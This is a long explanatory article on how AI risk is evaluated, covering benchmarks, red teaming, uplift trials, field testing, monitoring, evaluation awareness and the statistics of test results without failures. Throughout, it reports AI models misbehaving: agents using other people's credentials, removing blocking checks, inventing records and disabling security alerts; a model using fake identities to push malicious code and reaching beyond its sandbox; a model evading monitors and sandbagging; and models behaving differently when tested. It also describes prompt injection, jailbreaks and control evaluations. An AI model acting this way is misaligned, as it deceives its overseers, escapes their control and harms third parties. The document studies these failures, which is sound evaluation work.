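A model that does well on one hazard can do badly on another. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a loophole without doing the task. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reward hacked 62.8% of the time.

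The ranking changed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, like the scanned letter in the hospital. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A hospital worried about scanned letters should therefore look at the prompt injection ranking and check how many attempts each figure allows.

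Emmerson and colleagues found smaller changes of order. Anthropic's models had the best average on all four risks, but second place went to OpenAI for CBRN and manipulation, xAI for cyberattacks, and the Chinese developer Z.ai for loss of control. Their website also lets users include capability, because a harmful response from a more capable model may do more damage. If s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a scale of 0 to 100, and w is the weight the user gives to capability, then

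score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

If a capable model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a weaker one has s = 70 and c = 20, the capable model leads by 80 to 70 with w = 0 but trails by 57 to 75 with w = 0.5. Neither weight is correct for every purpose, so anyone who calls a model "the safest" should say which hazard they mean and how they combined the scores.

### Red teaming

Red teamers can base each prompt on the previous response, which a fixed test can't do. A tester who plays the curious employee might ask for the neighbour's letter and get a refusal, then claim to be covering for the neighbour's doctor, then ask the assistant to compare two patients. NIST asked its red teamers afterwards whether they had produced any harmful results outside the planned scenario, which is an easy way to learn about harms that nobody had listed.

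With enough people, the search can be very thorough and find many failures. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every agent failed at least once, though the models are now old.

About 3.4% of the attacks succeeded, but a company can't use this rate to predict how often its agent will fail, because the participants were all trying to cause failures and most customers are not. The rate could also understate the danger from a determined attacker, who may need only one success and can reuse a method that works.

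OpenAI now gives much of this work to other AI agents. It says these auditors change a task and its surroundings, watch how the tested model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine notes that the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how common a problem is in real use.

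Comparing models by their failure rates in such a search can also be misleading. Anthropic warns that researchers often tailor the scenarios to the models they were working with at the time. If they spend a week refining a scenario to make one model fail and then try it on another, the second may do better only because nobody looked for a version that would make it fail.

### Testing what a model tends to do

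An AI system can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the discharge assistant can't open a patient's medication chart but finds a doctor's password in the notes. Capability discovery would show whether it can log in with the password, while a test of its tendencies would show whether it does so when nobody has asked it to. Testers build such situations with an obstacle, a forbidden shortcut and an honest alternative, such as reporting that the chart is unavailable.

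OpenAI runs fixed tests of this kind on each new model. They check whether the model bypasses an explicit denial, conceals an obstacle from the user, takes destructive actions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. However, a model may recognise the test and act differently.

In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about how someone is testing or scoring them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though it overstated how often they failed. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what a test is for may help explain the gap. With other beliefs or other tests, the error could go the other way and make models look better than they are.

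### Uplift trials

Evaluators can run an uplift trial to test whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous procedure. As in the 2024 trial with doctors, only some participants get access to the model. Assigning access at random makes it unlikely that the more skilled participants all end up in one group.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Together, the tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

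Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. In one of the individual tasks, cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit. It didn't test trained biologists or the stronger models released since.

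### Field testing

Field testers watch what happens when people use a system for ordinary purposes. NIST compared field testing with two other methods in a pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), reported in November 2025. Developers submitted applications for three tasks: planning a trip, suggesting meals, and discussing television series without giving away the plot. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, red teamers who tried to break the rules, and ordinary users who pursued their own goals. Annotators then judged 508 conversations.

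NIST's tasks stand in for more serious ones. Plot spoilers represent private or dangerous information, and false travel advice represents confident falsehoods in general. This lets testers work without real secrets, but how an application handles spoilers might not predict how it handles medical records. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application could not pass by refusing to discuss television.

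NIST published example scores for one application per task, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, but the scores for a single application depended heavily on the test method. The travel planner looked almost free of risk with the fixed prompts and worse when people tested it. The meal planner looked worst with the fixed prompts, which included requests for recipes for someone with a nut allergy and for burgers that were "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users may seldom have made such requests.

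Users are not always good judges of risk. In field testing, the travel planner's risk score was 1.67 based on users' answers and 3.06 based on annotators' judgements. Perhaps travellers couldn't tell that a route was wrong until they tried to take it. For the television guide, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 against the annotators' 3.58.

Field testing can also reveal effects that don't appear in a transcript. NIST asked users how likely they were to cook the suggested meal or take the suggested trip. The hospital could run the assistant on two wards for a month, then ask family doctors whether they acted on the letters or check whether junior doctors had stopped reading the charts.

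### Monitoring, and why OpenAI combines methods

Monitoring continues after release and covers situations nobody planned for. The hospital can record every correction doctors make to a draft. If they start correcting more doses, something has probably changed in the assistant or the records. The corrections don't reveal errors the doctors missed, so the hospital also needs reports from family doctors and patients.

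OpenAI monitors agents working inside the company. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. A tester probably wouldn't have thought of that misunderstanding. But monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a safeguard that blocks an action prevents anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. Rare failures may also take a long time to appear. Models are hard to compare because each works on different tasks for different people. OpenAI partly solves this by having several models continue the same set of real conversations, with private details removed and tool responses simulated. However, a model may notice when a simulated response looks wrong.

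OpenAI argues for combining methods because each covers a different gap. Fixed tests allow clean comparisons, but mostly cover failures that are already known. Monitoring covers real work, but not under controlled conditions. Auditor agents can find rare failures, including some that would be too harmful to wait for in real use, but don't measure how common they are. When an audit exposes a gap, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a fixed test from it. It can then run that test on later models and use it to check whether a safeguard works.

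The hospital can do the same with its scanned letters. Suppose red teamers discover that the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a scan. The supplier then creates 200 scans with hidden instructions and adds a filter. To measure how much the filter helps, the supplier has to run all 200 both with and without it, because the failure rate with the filter alone gives no comparison. Monitoring the assistant on the wards might later reveal a kind of scan that the 200 don't include.

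Some evidence that this works comes from OpenAI, which built tests from failures it had observed in models that work for long periods. It found that improving the models' results on those tests also made them behave more safely in real use. This is better evidence for a risk test than the test's resemblance to a threat model, but developers can get it only for harms that have already begun to occur.

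## Why a benchmark score does not show that risk is absent

A new model has no record of failures in real use, but its benchmark scores are usually available on the day it comes out. It is tempting to treat a high score as a sign that the model is safe. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. The model scored well on a benchmark.
2. A model that scores well on this benchmark is less likely to cause harm.
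3. If failures are rare on average, severe failures are rare too.
4. The inputs in the test are like the ones the model will get in use.
5. The model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.
6. So the model is unlikely to cause serious harm.

The argument is fairly good if all five premises are true. But a published score shows only that the model scored well, and each of the other four premises needs its own evidence.

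### Ability can raise or lower risk

Most well-known benchmarks measure ability, and for some harms more ability means more risk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. This helps Firefox users because Mozilla can fix what the model finds, but a criminal trying to break into a company's network needs the same ability.

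A benchmark run on an underlying model also gives the same score for two products built on it, even when their risks are very different. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research tasks. An older model answers those requests instead.

The risk of accidents, by contrast, usually falls as models become more capable. If the supplier of the discharge assistant switched to a more capable model, the assistant would probably copy fewer outdated doses. But it might also become better at following an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a scanned letter, which would increase the risk from attacks.

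### Safety benchmarks that track ability

Some safety benchmarks also largely measure ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of benchmarking, highlights a 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. This raises the concern of "safetywashing", in which a developer makes a model more capable and then presents the higher safety score as progress on safety.

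A model's score on a test of truthfulness also depends on how many facts it can recall. Likewise, a model trained on a wider range of text will do better on the philosophy questions that Prandi and colleagues linked to loss of control, regardless of how it would act when making a real decision.

Suppose that scores on a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark have a correlation of 0.9 across many models. Differences in capability then account, statistically, for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in safety scores. The safety benchmark still has some value, since a more capable model may really be better at noticing that a user is in crisis. But anyone who wants to know whether a developer's safety work had any effect should compare the developer's model with others of similar capability.

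That finding is two years old, and newer results don't all fit the pattern. Gray Swan's December 2026 rankings put different companies on top for reward hacking and for prompt injection, so a single general ability can't explain both orders. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents became much more accurate without becoming much more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as the most capable the company has broadly deployed but harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so one property that matters for safety got worse as ability grew. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model and the safeguards it added.) Some safety measures evidently rise with capability, while others barely move or fall, so evaluators have to check the correlation for each benchmark they use.

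### What an average can hide

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing usually produces an average, which is a poor guide to the worst failures. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, but an attacker with many tries could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 50% chance in 330.

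The attempts may not be independent, which could make the risk higher or lower. For example, 99.79% of the attacks might never work and the rest might work every time. The average would be the same, but an attacker who learned one of the working attacks would need only one try. For longer attacks, OpenAI reports a more useful figure: the rate at which the model avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, and how that rate changes as n grows.

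An average that is accurate across many situations can also be badly wrong about one of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used invented identities to press a real software developer to approve malicious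 code.

Both results can be correct, because a model can behave well in nearly all of a broad set of scenarios and still misbehave in 21% of runs in a narrow one. Most people who use a Claude model will never run a hacking exercise with the safeguards off, but a security company might, and it would learn very little about its own risk from a result described as "low".

### Test prompts and real requests

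Test inputs can differ from real ones, and evaluators can partly measure the difference. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity by the words in the prompts and by a neural network's representation of their meaning.

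| | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts compared with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts compared with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to each other as they are to what people typed. On their own, these figures are weak evidence of a problem, because a benchmark that tests how a model handles requests for bombs and malware should look different from ordinary questions.

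Kaur also has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on any similarity score. Let Q(x) be the share of the test made up of input x, and P(x) its share of real use. Let h(x) be 1 if the model responds harmfully to x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

harm rate in the test = sum of Q(x)h(x) over all inputs

harm rate in use = sum of P(x)h(x) over all inputs

Suppose the model causes harm on every input of one kind and on no others, and that this kind makes up almost none of the test but almost all of real use. The test will probably show no harm, even though the harm rate in use is close to 100%. A test that shows no harm therefore places no upper limit on harm in use unless the evaluator adds a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the test inputs relate to the inputs in real use.

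For example, the evaluator might assume that no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test. If the test rate is 0.2% and c is 5, the rate in use can't exceed 1%. The assumption fails if the test left out inputs that occur in use. If half of the real records have a scanned letter and the discharge assistant's test contained none, no value of c is large enough.

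The hospital avoided most of this difficulty in its functional accuracy test by drawing discharges at random from its own wards, which made P and Q nearly the same. People who test for misuse can't do that, because attackers choose the inputs. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon but answer when someone asks how people used to make it. Once attackers learn that the past tense works, they will use it, and P will move towards the inputs on which the model fails.

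Kaur cautions that her real queries come from ordinary use, which is only part of what a deployed model receives. The benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and she thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Until one exists, her figures support criticizing the use of AdvBench to predict harm among ordinary users, but they don't show how well it predicts what attackers will achieve.

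### When the model recognises the test

A model may treat inputs as a test even when they are perfectly realistic. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

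That complaint seems fair, because the size matters a great deal. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If evaluators observe a failure rate r, then the failure rate when the model believes the situation is real is

r / (1 − a)

With an observed rate of 3%, the real rate would be about 5% if the model recognised 43% of the tests, and 30% if it recognised 90% of them.

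This uncertainty applies to one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, apart from Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. The drop could be due to better training or better detection of tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the same two explanations for why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise.

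Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's study of metagaming found models that behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the hacking exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because a model that has recognised the test has a reason to behave well that it may not have later.

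### Low scores and the argument from inability

A low capability score might show that a model is safe, even though a high one doesn't. Developers relied on this argument for years, and it is much better than inferring safety from a high score. Suppose that causing some harm requires an ability, that any model with the ability would pass a certain test, and that a new model fails the test after a serious attempt to elicit the ability. Then the model lacks the ability and can't cause the harm by itself, whatever it tends to do and whoever is using it. The argument doesn't require predicting what users will ask for or whether the model will refuse.

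Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025) cited Lawrence Chan of METR, who said that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. A model that failed a biology quiz seemed unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. But this argument was getting harder to make because scores were rising quickly. Models reached human level on GPQA's science questions within a year of the benchmark's release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench section about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

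Once a model passes a biology quiz, its developer can no longer cite the quiz as a reason for confidence that the risk is low. The model may still be of little help in a laboratory, as the trial with 153 novices suggests for models from mid-2025. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year, and for biology he was largely right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

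Developers then have to argue that the model can't cause harm while the safeguards are in place, which requires testing the safeguards. Shlegeris compares one approach, the control evaluation, to bank security. A bank assumes that a few of its tellers are dishonest and checks whether they could steal despite its security. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model wants to defeat the safeguards, help it look for ways to do so, and measure how often it succeeds. When Transformer asked whether the field was ready to depend on such tests, Chan answered "not at all". The tests were still rudimentary and nobody had standardised them.

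Developers still argue that their models are unable to cause more serious harms. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the tests behind Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Teams of experts worked with the model on difficult research problems, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement, but asks which result would have changed it. If Anthropic hasn't said in advance what score would count as crossing the threshold, it can describe any modest improvement as falling short.

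Poor elicitation can also produce a low score by hiding an ability, as the standard harness did on ARC-AGI-3. Or the model may hide the ability deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without getting caught. This means that monitors alone can't guarantee that a low score reflects a model's real ability, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

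A model's lack of ability prevents only harms that require skill. A model that can't design a virus can still tell a patient's family the wrong dose of a drug, and may do so more often than a more capable model.

### Hidden properties and safety cases

Some risks depend on a property that a model could conceal from every test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't verify that a model has no hidden objectives or won't deceive its users. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model that never had one, so the results can't distinguish between the two, and more results of the same kind don't help.

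They think regulation has overlooked this. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and found none for which outside evaluators have enough access to check every kind of claim. They checked only four of the documents against the primary legal text, so some individual ratings may be wrong, but the general point holds if there is even one demand that evaluators can't verify.

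Seth and Sankarapu's claim is narrower than their title suggests. They object only to using behavioural tests to show that a hidden property is absent. They accept that such tests are enough to show that a capability is present, and to set limits on bias or on failures under specified conditions. The hospital can find out how often its assistant confuses two drugs by checking letters, because there is no reason to expect the assistant to behave differently in the test.

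The argument is also strongest for a model that hides its objective perfectly, and a less capable hider might reveal it. Suppose a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in half of all testing campaigns, and a model without one would never appear to have one. A campaign that finds no sign of a hidden objective then halves the odds that one exists. Mythos 5 misbehaved in front of its testers, so behavioural tests can catch some failures of this general kind, but nobody knows how often a more capable model would reveal a hidden objective.

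To address the remaining gap, Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a response is deceptive. They cite a study in which probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, 10,000 responses would produce about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that any single technique can mislead and propose using three together in a voluntary pilot. These techniques require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack.

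Another reply is that the conclusion doesn't have to rest on a single test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and medical-device regulators have long relied on such arguments. A developer might combine capability tests, behavioural tests, probes, monitoring and limits on what the model can access, so that each covers weaknesses in the others. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this works for narrower claims. Their objection concerns hidden objectives. Aeroplanes, they argue, have relatively well-understood failures and operate within limits set by physics, while nothing comparable yet exists for advanced AI.

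Combining pieces of evidence helps less when they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and each of three clean results would halve the odds. If the results are independent, the suspicion falls to 1.4%. If one act of concealment would produce all three, they count as one result, and the suspicion falls only to 5.3%. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that someone is testing it, more behavioural tests can't get around that strategy. A developer gains more from evidence that concealment wouldn't affect, such as a lock on the model's network access.

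Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.2 is an example of a combined argument. It consists of numbered claims that the company carries over from earlier models and updates for each release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged that the new model's abilities had weakened several claims, but thought the conclusion still held because the argument had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz broadly accepts this, but worries that a company can dismiss each small weakening and keep an argument long after it has stopped being convincing. A company could check for this by periodically reassessing the whole case without the weakened claims.

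### Reading the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month. The table sorts some of the main results by the question they answer. The mathematics score comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI also published the computer-use score at launch.

| Result | Purpose | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Benchmarking | Astra is very good at difficult mathematics questions of this kind |
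| With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step | Capability discovery | Astra has at least this much ability, which meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
| 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmarking, and the closest of these to functional accuracy | Astra does better than Sol on these computer tasks |
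| 99.79% average resistance to indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% | Risk testing | These attacks succeed about one-eighteenth as often as before |
| About half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks | Risk testing | OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra less often on work like OpenAI's own |

OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. This result belongs under capability discovery because ARC Prize reached that figure only with the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is bad news for safety because the benchmark tests hacking ability. Since 100% is the maximum score, the test can't establish an upper limit on that ability.

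The table has no true functional accuracy result because a general-purpose model is not built for a single task. The card also includes HealthBench, which covers health questions. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench values after finding that it had misconfigured the test. A hospital relying on the first version would have used the wrong figures for nearly three weeks.

OpenAI built its main set of risky conversations from cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also ran those tests without the filters that protect the finished product. Both choices probably make Astra look worse than the product will be in ordinary use. The comparison with older models on the fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) favours Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier GPT models,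 so those models were bound to do badly. Astra also improved against attackers that adapt to its answers, which is more convincing evidence that it is harder to jailbreak.

A flag requires both misbehaviour and a monitor that detects it. The halved number of flags therefore doesn't establish that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, although it looks like the strongest evidence about Astra's tendencies because the tasks came from real work inside OpenAI. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. OpenAI's findings give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming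 harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar weakening of monitoring in other pre-release tests. The effect is probably smaller than in the example, because most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors. Having people closely read a sample of unflagged tasks would help to show how much misbehaviour the monitors missed.

Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI said readers should consider that absence alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

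None of these results shows whether the overall risk went up or down. If Astra attempts harmful intrusions half as often as Sol but is four times as likely to succeed at each attempt, successful intrusions will double. OpenAI has added monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, which may stop many of these intrusions. To know whether it stops enough, someone would have to measure how often the monitoring catches a model as capable as Astra that is trying to evade it.

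## How much a test without failures proves

OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. That would hold even for a perfect test, in which every prompt is typical of real use, the grader makes no mistakes, and the model can't detect that it's being tested. A run without failures would still be compatible with a range of failure rates. More test cases narrow that range, and evaluators can calculate by how much.

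### The chance of a clean result

If a model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts, it has a chance of 1 − p of responding safely to a randomly chosen one. Over n independent trials,

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, one of the sets of harmful requests that Kaur studied, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses on a test of that size about 59% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59). Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. The table gives her figures for several harm rates and test sizes.

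| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Evaluators don't know the true harm rate, so they use the formula in reverse. They look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and treat it as an upper bound:

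upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model at that limit would give about 5,700 harmful responses to a million similar prompts.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one such test in twenty would show no failures. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. Some software reports a two-sided interval instead, with an upper end of 0.71% for the same result.

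If the repaired discharge assistant writes 400 letters without a dangerous error, the upper bound on its dangerous error rate is 0.75%. With 20,000 discharges a year, that still allows up to about 150 dangerous drafts a year. The clean retest also doesn't show that the repair worked. The first test found three dangerous errors in 400 letters, which was compatible with a true rate as low as 0.15%. At that rate, the unrepaired assistant would pass the retest 55% of the time.

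Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". In one of their examples, a study ran an OpenAI model 2,800 times and saw no instance of a particular misbehaviour, which puts the upper bound on its rate at 0.11%, or about one run in 900. They also cite a figure of 0.0% from the GPT-6 Astra system card. A reader needs the number of samples to turn such a figure into a bound.

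### Why 10,000 prompts are not enough

A footnote in IMDA's *Starter Kit* gets this arithmetic wrong. It puts the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000 per risk category. But with 10,000 prompts, a model that fails 0.01% of the time has a 36.8% chance of a clean result, so the test has only a 63% chance of detecting the problem. For 99.99%, the evaluator needs

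n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100 prompts

The footnote cites AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), where the figure appears in a guest article by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, a testing company. The mistake probably comes from dividing 1 by 0.0001, which gives the number of prompts that would produce one failure on average. A tester who runs that many prompts still has a good chance of seeing no failures.

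The correction strengthens the article's conclusion that brute-force testing for rare failures is impractical. The error matters more to someone who runs 10,000 prompts, sees no failures and cites the footnote. At 99.99% confidence, that result shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.09%, nine times the rate in the footnote.

Most real tests are far smaller. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. If a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8% with 50 prompts and 1.5% with 200. Those sizes are reasonable for finding common faults. In the Singapore pilot that AI Verify Foundation describes, most testers used a few hundred cases, which can lower the bound to about 1% at best.

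### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows which harm rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result, but not how much more confident the result should make anyone. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio. She compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate has some elevated value p, and that it has an acceptable value rp, where r is less than 1. She mostly sets r to 0.5, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. For a clean result,

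likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

A test without failures lowers the odds that a model has the higher of two possible failure rates. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of seeing no failures at the higher rate divided by the probability at the lower rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person should go from 50% to about 7%.

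One harmful response among the 520 also changes the odds, and Kaur compares the two results as evidence. The table gives her figures as factors.

| Elevated rate (the acceptable rate is half) | Effect of a clean result on the odds of the elevated rate | Effect of one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides them by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Divides them by 3.7 | Divides them by 1.8 |
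| 0.1% | Divides them by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.95 |

At a 1% harm rate, a test with no harmful responses is stronger evidence than a test with one, by a factor of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale Kaur uses. On average, a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate would give two or three. One harmful response is fewer than either, so it also suggests the lower rate, but less strongly than none would.

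The order reverses for rare harms, where one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. A clean result is the most likely outcome whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two. One failure is less likely at either rate, but it is about one and a half times as probable at 0.1% as at 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13%. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

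These figures concern how often harm occurs. As in capability discovery, one reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a particular output at all.

### What a benchmark of affordable size can certify

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to calculate the lowest harm rate at which a clean benchmark result can be informative. Let N be the largest number of prompts anyone can afford, and t the likelihood ratio that the evaluator requires. Then

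lowest harm rate ≈ ln(1/t) / (N(1 − r))

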